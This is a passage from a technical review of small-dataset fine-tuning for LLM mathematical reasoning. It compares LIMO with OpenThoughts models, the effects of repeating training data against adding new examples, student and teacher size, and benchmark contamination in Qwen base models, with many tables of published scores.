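The model that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenThoughts-114k scored below LIMO. But OpenThinker-32B, which the OpenThoughts team trained from the same base model, beat LIMO in Sun and colleagues' independent tests. The team's model card, *OpenThinker-32B* (2025), shows a similar lead, with 66.0% on AIME24 against 56.7% for LIMO. The table compares all three groups' measurements.

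| Tested by | LIMO, AIME24 | OpenThoughts-114k model, AIME24 | LIMO, MATH500 | OpenThoughts-114k model, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 57.1 | 50.2 | 94.8 | 80.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 56.7 | 66.0 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | 53.8 | 64.2 | | |

The three groups report similar AIME24 scores for LIMO but disagree about the model trained on the larger dataset. The only low score comes from the one run that the dataset's makers did not carry out. Ye and colleagues attribute it to "unfocused problem selection", but a model that others trained on the same problems scored 14 to 16 points higher.

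The testing procedure on AIME24 probably isn't the cause. Ye and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 32,768 tokens. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* reports using the same settings and averaging five runs.

A difference in training is more likely. OpenThinker-32B was trained for three epochs in batches of 96, or about 3,600 updates, which took 2,880 H100 hours. Ye and colleagues name the data and base model for their baseline but not the number of epochs or the learning rate. Too few updates, or a learning rate suited to 817 examples rather than 114,000, could have left the baseline undertrained. Packing, which joins several examples into one sequence to save time, could also have hurt if it cut long traces into pieces. The OpenThoughts study suggests this is why another project lost accuracy with packing.

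Another possibility is that the prompt format differed between training and testing, which can have large and uneven effects. OpenThoughts tested Nemotron-Nano-8B with and without the system prompt that turns on its reasoning. Without that prompt, the model's score rose from 61.3% to 70.0% on AIME24 but fell from 55.9% to 23.2% on GPQA Diamond. Ye and colleagues' baseline also gained on contest mathematics and lost on GPQA.

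MATH500 scores also depend on the grader. The LIMO scores reported by Ye and colleagues and by the OpenThoughts researchers differ by 8 points, or 41 problems. When the OpenThoughts researchers graded one model with two programs for extracting the final answer, it scored 84.4% with one and 89.0% with the other. Another model scored 55.0% and 82.2%. MATH500 scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even though a test of 500 problems has little sampling noise.

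LIMO finished about three problems behind OpenThinker-32B on AIME24, a well-trained model with 140 times as many examples. OpenThoughts' own figures still make small datasets look good in general. On the same card, s1.1, with 1,000 examples, scored 64.7% on AIME24, one point below OpenThinker-32B, and it needed a small fraction of the computing. The gap is wider on the later card for *OpenThinker2-32B*, which lists 59.3% for s1.1 and 68.0% for OpenThinker-32B. Neither model changed between the two cards, so the 5-point shift for s1.1 is a fair indication of how far averages of a few runs can move.

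### Larger open datasets

Open projects have since moved to larger training sets. OpenThinker2-32B, trained on about a million examples, scored 76.7% on AIME24, about level with DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size (74.7%). Its MATH500 score was 90.8%, almost the same as with 114,000 examples. Nvidia used 5 million responses for its OpenReasoning models in July 2025, and later that year the Allen Institute for AI used more than two million supervised examples for Olmo 3, its family of fully open models.

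## Repeating a small dataset against adding new examples

Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning made two passes over its examples, while LIMO's made 15 over 800 examples and s1's made five over 1,000. Researchers usually treat the number of passes as a detail of the recipe, so a comparison between a small dataset and a large one often also compares many passes with few. In February 2026, Kopiczko and colleagues separated the two effects by holding the total amount of training constant and varying how much of it was repetition. Repeating a few traces many times produced better models than a single pass over many traces.

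### A fixed update budget

The number of gradient updates in a training run is

$$\text{updates} = \frac{N \times E}{b}$$

where N is the number of distinct examples, E the number of epochs and b the batch size. Kopiczko and colleagues used a batch size of one, so each update follows the gradient from a single trace. With a budget of 51,200 updates, a model can see 51,200 traces once, 3,200 traces 16 times or 400 traces 128 times. These runs lie on one diagonal of a grid of dataset sizes and epoch counts. They take about the same computing, but the last needs only 1/128 as many traces from the teacher.

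On tests made up of AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 points higher after 128 passes over 400 traces than after one pass over 51,200. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B also did better with more passes over fewer traces, but Qwen3-4B got worse again after too many passes. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B at a higher learning rate than the other two models (3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> against 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>), so its size may not be the only reason for the decline.

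The learning rate was tuned on the one-epoch run and reused for the others. This favours the one-epoch run, so the true advantage of repetition may be larger than the measured one.

### Unfinished answers

An unfinished response has no final answer and scores zero. The one-epoch models finished 24% of their responses, while models trained for 32 epochs finished up to 89%. The table gives details for Olmo3-7B on GPQA, with four responses to each of 198 questions.

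| Training set | Epochs | Responses finished | Correct, of all responses | Correct, of finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 traces | 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 12,800 traces | 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 3,200 traces | 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

The 27-point gap between the first and last rows arises almost entirely because the 16-epoch model finished more of its responses. When the one-epoch model finished, it was right slightly more often than the 16-epoch model, but this comparison is biased in its favor because the questions it finished were probably easier. If it had guessed among the four options whenever it ran out of room, though, it would have scored about 31%, and the gap would have shrunk to roughly 10 points. Cutting off the thinking and forcing an answer, as in s1's budget forcing, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from better reasoning.

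The reason repetition teaches a model to stop is not obvious. Every trace has one ending, so the model that saw 51,200 traces once and the model that saw 400 traces 128 times were both trained on 51,200 endings. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure helps a model learn the convention of concluding. Another possibility is that a model fails to stop because its text wanders or loops earlier on and so never reaches a point where stopping is likely.

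*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this second explanation. The study tracked several base models through eight epochs on 20,480 long mathematics traces. Response length rose sharply early in training and then gradually fell, and responses tended to be longest when scores were lowest. Early checkpoints kept exploring unproductive paths, while later ones reached higher accuracy with shorter traces. The one-epoch models of Kopiczko and colleagues may still have been in the early stage, when responses are long.

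### Memorization as a stopping signal

Kopiczko and colleagues also measured token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training traces that the model predicts correctly. It rises with each pass, and when it nears 100% the model has effectively memorized the traces. In every setting, test scores stopped improving at about that point. It therefore makes sense to repeat a small dataset until the model has memorized it before spending money on more traces. Measuring token accuracy takes almost no extra computation, because training already computes the predictions.

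Olmo3-7B's test scores kept improving with more epochs, even though the loss on training traces approached zero and the loss on held-out traces rose substantially, which is usually a sign of overfitting. This can happen because the loss compares the model with one particular trace, and there are many good ways to solve a problem. Suppose a held-out trace continues with "Wait" where the model gives "Wait" a probability of 20% and "So" 60%. The loss for that token is 1.6. If more training moves the probabilities to 0.5% and 98%, the loss rises to 5.3, even if continuing with "So" leads to the same answer. Consistent with this, the model's predictions on held-out traces became more confident.

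Repetition also did less damage to general knowledge than adding new examples did. The researchers compared Olmo3-7B after many epochs on 200 traces with the same model after one epoch on larger sets, matching the number of updates. Both approaches lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but repetition lowered it less. MMLU scores depend on the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, so unfinished responses cannot explain this difference.

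They offer elicitation as one possible interpretation, in which many passes make the model confident in ways of reasoning it had already acquired in pretraining. This confidence would then carry over to new problems, even though the model's wording departs from the held-out traces. They say they don't know why memorizing the training set should coincide with better generalization.

Evidence from pretraining makes the result more surprising. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, found that repeating part of the pretraining data systematically damages the model, most severely at an intermediate number of repeats. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites the SmolLM2 developers, whose model stopped improving early when they repeated mathematics data for about ten epochs. These findings are compatible with the fine-tuning result if training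 on long traces mostly draws out existing abilities, since in pretraining the model has to acquire new knowledge.

### Weak teachers and wrong answers

To see whether the quality of the traces matters, Kopiczko and colleagues distilled one set from Qwen3-0.6B and another from Qwen3-8B. Models trained on the 8B traces scored higher overall. With both sets, training for more epochs on fewer traces worked better than training for fewer epochs on more traces. Repetition therefore helps even when the traces come from a weak teacher, but it doesn't make up for having one.

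They also separated the larger teacher's traces by whether the final answer was right, and found that training repeatedly on the wrong ones worked as well as training on the right ones. Li and colleagues had found only a small loss from wrong answers in their corruption experiments. The result is more striking with repetition, because a student that memorizes its training set also memorizes the wrong answers, yet this evidently doesn't harm its work on other problems.

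Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong traces may come from harder problems, the same confound as in Li and colleagues' comparison. The wrong traces are probably longer too. Difficulty or length may have made up for the errors, or correctness may hardly matter.

### Larger batches and larger datasets

A batch size of one is unusual, and it makes each update noisy. Going back over the same 400 traces might help mainly because it averages out this noise, in which case ordinary batches would remove the advantage. Ren and colleagues tested the question with batches of 32 and 256. All three of their runs on Qwen3-14B-Base had 640 updates:

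| Training set | Epochs | Batch size | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | | 14.7 | 77.8 | 44.1 |
| 20,480 examples | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 92.9 | 46.8 |
| About 2,500 examples | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 94.9 | 59.9 |
| 20,480 examples | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 95.1 | 63.3 |

At the same batch size and compute, eight passes over an eighth of the data scored 13.7 points higher on AIME24 and 13.1 higher on GPQA Diamond than one pass over all of it. The GPQA difference is about 26 questions, well beyond sampling noise. The repeated set also did better on an instruction-following test (63.4% against 59.8%), consistent with the MMLU result. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on a batch size of one.

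In the last row, both runs made eight passes over their data, and the full set beat the small one by 4.3 points on AIME24 and 3.4 on GPQA Diamond. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the data. But the larger run also used batches eight times bigger, so it processed eight times as many traces, and some of the gain could come from the extra computation. A run with 2,500 examples, batches of 256 and 64 epochs would separate the effect of variety from that of computation.

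They also looked for the point where repetition becomes harmful. Sixteen epochs with a declining learning rate kept scores stable or improved them on most tests. Only doubling the learning rate and holding it constant for all 16 epochs lowered scores broadly, even in mathematics. Response length then began to rise again, which may be a useful warning sign alongside token accuracy.

Repeating much larger datasets can help too. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a mixture of responses with and without reasoning traces. Each update used 128 sequences of 262,144 tokens, and an epoch took 3,600 updates, or about 120 billion tokens, thousands of times more than LIMO's whole dataset. Between the first and ninth epochs, the model's score rose from 43.1% to 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 4.2% to 13.5% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. By the ninth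 epoch the model had received nine times as many updates, so the gains show that one epoch was too few, but not that repeating data works better than adding new examples.

### A cost that appears later

Developers rarely stop after reasoning training. They may then train the model to follow instructions, and others may adapt it again. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) responds to the repetition result by testing the effects of such further training.

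Sheikh started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved 94.7% of the test problems (221 of the harder MATH500 problems with integer answers) when made to reason first. The training texts were the model's own correct solutions to other problems, so they could not teach it new mathematics. Sheikh trained three copies, each with a LoRA adapter, for 140 updates of 32 examples. The first trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second on 4,480 solutions once each. The third trained on the same 579 problems as the first, also about eight times each, but with a newly sampled correct solution every time. Sheikh then continued training each adapter on material unrelated to mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model has to reason before answering.

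| Reasoning training | Right after it | One epoch of general instructions | 20 updates on instructions, triple learning rate | 20 updates on puzzles with bare answers, triple learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, repeated | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| 579 problems, new solution each time | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The three models were indistinguishable after reasoning training, but the performance of the one trained on repeated solutions later collapsed. The third model trained on the same few problems and had no such loss, so the repeated texts must be the cause. New solutions also don't require new problems, which fits the OpenThoughts result that training on many answers to a few questions works nearly as well as training on one answer to each of many questions.

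The damage depends on the number of passes. In the test with instructions at triple the learning rate, the model lost little after three passes, 9.5 points after five (the number s1 used), and between 12 and 62 points after about eight, depending on the run. LIMO used 15 passes, more than Sheikh tested.

There is a partial explanation. LoRA's two small matrices, U and V, act on the model's weights through their product, so one update changes the weights by roughly

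$$U\,\Delta V + \Delta U\,V$$

and the same step moves the weights further when U and V are already large. Repetition had made U about twice as large (a norm of 27.8 against 14.2), and later training moved the repeated model's weights 1.6 times as far as those of the model that saw each solution once. Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one protected the repeated model during the epoch of general instructions. It did not fully protect it at the triple learning rate, where the repeated model still lost 9.4 points more than the model with 4,480 solutions.

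The ability was suppressed rather than lost. Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the accuracy, and so did 20 updates on reasoning traces that contained almost no mathematics. This fits the elicitation view well, since so few updates could hardly have retaught competition mathematics. Mixing a few of the original solutions into later training (6.25% of each batch) also prevented the drop in accuracy at the normal learning rate and reduced it at the higher one.

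LIMO and s1 started from instruction-tuned models and trained all of the weights, so the result may not apply to them. Sheikh's base model was also so close to its accuracy ceiling that the reasoning training could not improve it. However, Sheikh cites a study by Kang and colleagues in which more epochs of supervised fine-tuning could give better scores at first but worse scores after reinforcement learning on the same skill.

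Sheikh also ran the most direct check on the elicitation reading, using a skill the model did not have. The base model could multiply two five-digit base-7 numbers only 0.2% of the time within 2,048 tokens. After the same amount of training on worked solutions, the model trained on repeated examples solved 37.9% of new problems, while the model that saw each example once solved 66.3%. This is only one artificial task, but the result is what one would expect if repetition is good at bringing out existing abilities and poor at teaching new ones.

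### How much of LIMO's lead was repetition?

LIMO's training took only about 190 updates at a batch size of 64. If Ye and colleagues trained their OpenThoughts-114k baseline for a single epoch, they compared 15 passes over a small set with one pass over a large one, so repetition may explain part of the result they describe as "less is more".

The baseline's scores rose on contest mathematics and fell on GPQA, which fits this explanation. Ren and colleagues saw a similar pattern after one epoch on mathematics traces, with large gains in mathematics and small or negative changes elsewhere. Most of the losses disappeared with further training.

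Undertraining probably doesn't explain the NuminaMath model's 6.5% on AIME24, though. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 short NuminaMath solutions for eight epochs, and its AIME24 score fell slightly, from 14.7% to 14.0%.

Repetition also cannot explain every success of a small dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues report training times for s1K and their full pool that are in about the same ratio as the sizes of the two sets, so both runs probably lasted five epochs. s1K therefore seems to have matched the full pool without extra passes. Sun and colleagues used five epochs throughout their experiments, and AIME24 accuracy kept rising well beyond 1,000 traces. OpenThinker-32B overtook LIMO after only three passes over 114,000 examples. Repeating a small set seems to be the better use of a limited budget, but a large set overtakes it when there is enough compute to go over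 the large set several times too.

Applying the fixed-budget results to LIMO also involves some extrapolation. Kopiczko and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model for 51,200 updates, about 270 times as many as LIMO received, and used traces under 10,000 tokens, while LIMO's run to as many as 16,384. The missing experiment, a small one, is to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 400 LIMO examples for 30 epochs, 800 for 15 and 2,000 for six. Each run would use 12,000 traces, counting repeats, which would remove the difference in updates that probably affected LIMO's own size comparison.

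## What the base model brings: size, pretraining and seen test problems

LIMO's first premise is that the base model already has the ability that fine-tuning brings out. If so, a model with less ability should gain less from the same demonstrations. LIMO's results fit this. After fine-tuning on the same 800 examples, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 68.3% on AIME24, while a 3-billion-parameter model scored only 2.5%. But these results don't show whether small models would learn more from a different kind of trace, or how much of a large model's score comes from memorizing the test problems.

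### Small students and long traces

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, compared long and short traces on ten instruction-tuned students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. This group is separate from both the *RIDE* group and the one that corrupted traces. For each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote a long trace and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote a short solution. The researchers kept only the problems that both teachers solved, so each student could train on the same problems in either form.

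Every student trained for two epochs. Its score is the average over five tests: MATH, AMC23, AIME24, OlympiadBench and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). The last column gives the difference on MATH alone.

| Student | Average, long traces | Average, short solutions | Long minus short, MATH only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −4.8 |
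| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +0.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger ones did better with long traces. The small students' losses from long traces are real, because chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2 points on MATH. The differences on that test are all multiples of 0.02 points, which implies that it has 5,000 problems. The large students' gains are less certain because AIME24 and AMC23 each count for a fifth of the average but have only 30 and 40 problems here. Together they account for three quarters of the 32-billion-parameter model's 13.7-point gain.

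Both kinds of training may also have done little for some student models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 68% on MATH after either kind, while the OpenThoughts team measured 70.8% on MATH500 for the same model before any fine-tuning. The tests and graders differ, but the scores show no sign of a large improvement.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to small models' limited capacity to absorb complex reasoning, but their two epochs of training may also have been too few. In their example of a failure, the 3-billion-parameter student trained on long traces kept repeating its thoughts and never stopped. Kopiczko and colleagues saw the same problem in larger models after one epoch on long traces, and more epochs largely fixed it. Li and colleagues also tested their models with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, and this makes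 loops more likely. Training the small students for 10 or 20 epochs would show how much of the gap is due to capacity.

Factors other than size also matter. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which had extra training in mathematics, showed a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size. This comparison comes closer to testing LIMO's knowledge premise than LIMO's own comparison of two Qwen generations does, because its two models share a size and a generation. They still differ in their training after pretraining, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

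### Weaker teachers and mixed traces

Li and colleagues also tested whether small students learn better from weaker teachers, using short solutions by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored higher with the smaller teacher (20.4 against 16.9), while the 32-billion-parameter student scored higher with the larger one (59.5 against 53.0).

There is little evidence that small students learn better from weak teachers. For the smallest student, 2.5 points of the weak teacher's 3.5-point lead come from five AMC23 problems, and the two teachers were within a point of each other on MATH. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairs of Gemma and Llama teachers, the difference for students under 3 billion parameters was always less than 2 points, and in one case it favoured the larger teacher. The finding that large students benefit from strong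 teachers held up better.

Mixing long traces with short solutions worked better than using either alone. With one long trace for every four short solutions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.9 across five tests, compared with 43.4 for short solutions only and 40.3 for long traces only. On MATH it scored 64.7%, against 61.0% and 56.2%. Its responses averaged 1,249 tokens, compared with 576 for the model trained on short solutions and 3,385 for the one trained on long traces. Li and colleagues chose the one-to-four ratio because it scored highest on the same five tests, so the gain is probably slightly inflated.

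They explain the result by saying that a mixture stays closer to what a small model would write itself. A second mixture doesn't fit this explanation well. Mixing solutions from the 72-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter teachers in a 1:4 ratio gave an average of 45.8, while the teachers alone gave 39.7 and 39.4. If closeness to the student were what mattered, the small teacher alone should have done better than the large one. Variety among the solutions may account for part of the benefit, as it did in Sheikh's experiments with newly sampled solutions.

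### Hard for which student?

The study varied the form of the traces but kept the problems fixed, so it doesn't directly show which problems suit a small student model. Its results do make it unlikely that one training set is best for every model, and there is probably no single best level of problem difficulty either.

The ability estimates in *RIDE* show how much the most useful training problems can differ between two models. Suppose that a student model learns most from problems it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, with an estimated ability of −0.54, these problems have difficulties between −1.64 and 0.56 under the item response formula. QwQ-32B, with an ability of 2.81, would solve them between 90% and 99% of the time. LIMO's July filter keeps problems that a strong reasoning model solves one to three times in 32 attempts. If that model were as able as QwQ-32B,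 the filter would reject almost every problem in Qwen2.5-7B's range. Qwen2.5-7B would solve a problem that QwQ-32B solves 6% of the time only about once in 450 attempts.

The evidence on whether such a band is right for fine-tuning is mixed:

- The *LIMR* experiments support it, because a small model improved on AIME24 with problems chosen to suit it but not with LIMO's. But the two runs also used different training methods.
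- The students of Yu, Liang and colleagues improved on problems they could already solve almost every time, so the band may extend to problems that are easy for the student.
- Ma, Liang and colleagues provide a reason to include harder ones, since supervised fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on the questions their model had always failed.

A plausible reading is that reinforcement learning needs problems the student sometimes solves, since otherwise it has no success to reward, while supervised fine-tuning can use harder ones because the teacher supplies the solution. The student still has to be able to follow the trace. A direct test would be to measure each student's own pass rates and train students of several sizes on difficulty bands of equal width, with one teacher and traces of equal length.

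### Four reasoning habits in two base models

Besides knowledge, a base model may already have the habits that long traces demonstrate. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for four of them:

- Verification is checking an intermediate result.
- Backtracking is dropping an approach that has failed.
- Subgoal setting is breaking the problem into smaller targets.
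- Backward chaining is working from the desired result towards the starting point.

They tested on Countdown, the number puzzle that Chandra and colleagues also used. In one puzzle, the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, which (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 reaches. The game needs almost no mathematical knowledge, so it tests a model's reasoning habits separately from its knowledge fairly well.

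"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" compares Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B after 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning procedure. Both began with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate at around step 30. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen already verified its work, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backward from the goal more often than Llama, according to a classifier based on GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-3B even showed these four habits more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which rarely backtracked.

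Gandhi and colleagues then tried to teach Llama the habits. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed chosen combinations of them, fine-tuned the models on these solutions (a step they call priming) and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama primed with solutions that included backtracking matched or exceeded the unprimed Qwen model. When the priming data contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

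In two controls, Llama stayed at 30% to 35% with empty reasoning sections and with sections filled with placeholder tokens to the same length as the real traces, so extra room to think was not enough. Empty traces also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it already had.

Gandhi and colleagues found that priming with solutions that reached wrong answers worked as well as priming with correct ones, whereas Chandra and colleagues had found wrong solutions much less useful in the same game. The results probably differ because Gandhi and colleagues followed the priming with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and can correct what the wrong examples taught. LIMO has no reinforcement learning stage, so the result supports its emphasis on form less directly than it seems to.

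The last experiment added the habits to Llama through pretraining data. All four habits were rare in 200,000 documents from each of two collections of mathematical web text. Gandhi and colleagues built one set of documents rich in the habits and a control set with few, had a language model rewrite both in the same question-thought-answer format, and continued Llama's pretraining on one or the other. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the enriched set did about as well as Qwen, while the model trained on the control set improved little.

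Each set contained 8.3 million tokens, roughly the amount in 800 traces of 10,000 tokens. A dataset of LIMO's size might therefore be large enough to teach these habits to a model that lacks them, which makes it harder to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it. But LIMO needs more than these habits. Countdown requires arithmetic and persistence, while a model that backtracks well still can't solve an AIME problem without the relevant mathematics.

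### Qwen2.5 completes test problems from memory

A base model may also have seen the test problems during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that this contamination explained why reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen models but not Llama models. They gave each model the first part of test problems and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

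One MATH500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, which stop before 2<sup>24</sup> appears, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the problem word for word and then solved it. Llama3.1-8B continued with an unrelated question about divisors. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the problem's text.

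| Test | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 3.8 | 21.2 | 54.6 | 43.6 |
| AMC | 0.0 | 33.7 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| AIME24 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two tests from 2025 are the important control. If Qwen were just good at guessing how competition problems end, it would sometimes succeed on these too. It never does, so MATH500, AMC and AIME24 problems were almost certainly in its pretraining data.

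The completion test shows that a model has seen a problem, but not how much this helps its score. Wu and colleagues also checked whether models reached the right answer from a truncated problem. With 16 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 18.3% of AIME 2024 given the full text and 14.2% given only the first 40%, so about three quarters of its score seems to come from memory. On AIME 2025, the same truncation lowered its score from 6.9% to zero.

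This matters for the *LIMR* result above because the small model in that experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 16.7% on AIME24 before fine-tuning. If most of that score came from recalling problems seen in pretraining, the model would have scored only a few per cent without recall.

LIMO's developers started from an instruction-tuned general model and tested LIMO in a chat format, where models seem less able to draw on memory. Wu and colleagues' nearest equivalent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in chat format, which solved 12.9% of AIME24 when given the full text of each problem and 1.3% when given the first 60%. On MATH500 it solved 73.7% and 20.7%. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct kept nearly the same fraction of its score (38.2% and 10.0%), which suggests that a model can often work out the answer to an easy problem from its first 60%.

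Larger models seem to be more contaminated. The share of MATH500 problems that Qwen3 base models completed rose from 21.8% at 4 billion parameters to 32.0% at 8 billion and 43.6% at 14 billion. Wu and colleagues did not test a 32-billion-parameter model, but one of that size has probably memorised more than the 7-billion-parameter version.

Having seen test problems explains only part of Qwen's mathematical ability. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 5.2% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct 0.4% in chat format. Wu and colleagues also tested models on randomly generated arithmetic expressions that none of them could have seen. After reinforcement learning with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on these than the best of its 16 attempts before training. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never beat its own best of 16.

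### What n-gram deduplication rules out

Before selecting problems for the July dataset, Ye and colleagues removed from their pool the problems that shared n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) with the test benchmarks. This is a sensible precaution because the model trains on only 800 examples for 15 epochs, so it would see a leaked test problem 15 times and probably learn its answer.

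The method catches copies and near-copies but misses reworded problems. "Count the exponents k above 1 for which 2<sup>24</sup> equals some whole number to the power k" is the same problem as the MATH500 one, but the two share almost no run of words, and a Chinese translation shares none. Problems solved by the same method but with different numbers may also pass, depending on how long a matching run must be.

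Deduplication covers the fine-tuning set but not Qwen2.5's pretraining data. This is a particular problem under the LIMO hypothesis. If fine-tuning elicits what the model already knows, it may also elicit the answers to test problems the model saw in pretraining. Fine-tuning could then raise a test score by improving recall, even with no test problems in the fine-tuning set.

Deduplication also doesn't prevent researchers from making choices based on test scores. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), whose *MathArena* benchmark tests models on new competitions as they take place, count this as contamination too. Several results in this literature are open to this objection. For example, s1's best score with budget forcing and Huang and Guo's best of 16 combinations are each the highest of a set of AIME24 scores.

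### LIMO on AIME 2025

The simplest way to avoid test problems that the model saw in pretraining is to use a test newer than the model. The two 2025 AIME exams took place on 6 and 12 February, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on distillation for language agents. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct dates from 2024, so neither exam can have been in its pretraining data.

On 18 February, Ye and colleagues updated their project page to report that LIMO scored 44.6% on the 30 new problems, against 57.1% on AIME24. The table compares these scores with results from earlier experiments that tested the same model on both exams.

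| Model | AIME24 | AIME 2025 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO, February version | 57.1 | 44.6 | 12.5 |
| LIMO data, trained by Huang and Guo | 61.0 | 40.0 | 21.0 |
| 1,000 random OpenThoughts examples, same base model | 63.7 | 50.0 | 13.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 69.0 | 53.3 | 15.7 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 51.3 | 38.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no fine-tuning | 15.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

LIMO's drop from AIME24 to the 2025 exams is fewer than four problems, about one standard error for the difference between two separate 30-problem exams. Every fine-tuned model in the table lost at least 12 points, so the drop is not unusual. Either the 2025 exams were harder, or all these models, which descend from Qwen2.5, benefited from contamination of AIME24. We can't tell which from the scores alone. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs that AIME24 is contaminated, with many models scoring 10% to 20%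 above the expected level, which is about the size of LIMO's drop.

Even a new exam can include familiar problems: Balunovic and colleagues found that eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems had already appeared online in a similar form. LIMO solved about 13.4 problems per attempt. If it recalled all eight, which is the worst case, it still solved about 5.4 of the other 22, or about 25%. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because seeing a similar problem helps less than seeing the same one.

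### Results on tests newer than the base model

LIMO's main result is smaller but still holds on tests newer than the base model. Fine-tuning on a few hundred traces produced a model that solves over 40% of the problems on a new AIME. Sun, Zhou and colleagues also saw a large improvement on that exam's medium problems, as they did on AIME24.

Several other findings also pass:

- Random examples did about as well as LIMO's selected ones in Sun, Zhou and colleagues' replication, and better in Huang and Guo's runs.
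- More data still helped on the hard problems of AIME 2025, and the large OpenThoughts recipe also brought a big gain on the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament.
- The choice of teacher mattered more on the new test than on the old one. s1 and s1.1 tied on AIME24, but s1.1, with R1's traces, was far ahead on the first 2025 exam.

Contamination most distorts comparisons between different base models. LIMO's strongest evidence for the knowledge premise is that Qwen2.5 gained far more from LIMO's examples than Qwen1.5 did, but that comparison used only AIME24 and MATH500. A pretraining set with more mathematics probably also contains more test problems. Contamination may also inflate the improvement with model size, because larger models memorise more. The Countdown experiments, which use a puzzle with no fixed test set to leak, are better evidence that the base model matters, though they concern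 habits more than knowledge.

Comparisons between training sets are safer when they use a single base model, because both fine-tuned models start with the same memorised material. The s1 ablations, the experiments with corrupted traces and Ren and colleagues' larger-batch follow-up to Kopiczko and colleagues' repetition result are all of this kind, though a strict rule about dates would exclude them. The larger-batch runs need the most caution because their base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, completed a third of the AIME24 problems from memory, and extra epochs might make its recall more reliable as well as its reasoning. The advantage of repetition was almost as large on GPQA Diamond, a science test that Wu and colleagues did not examine.

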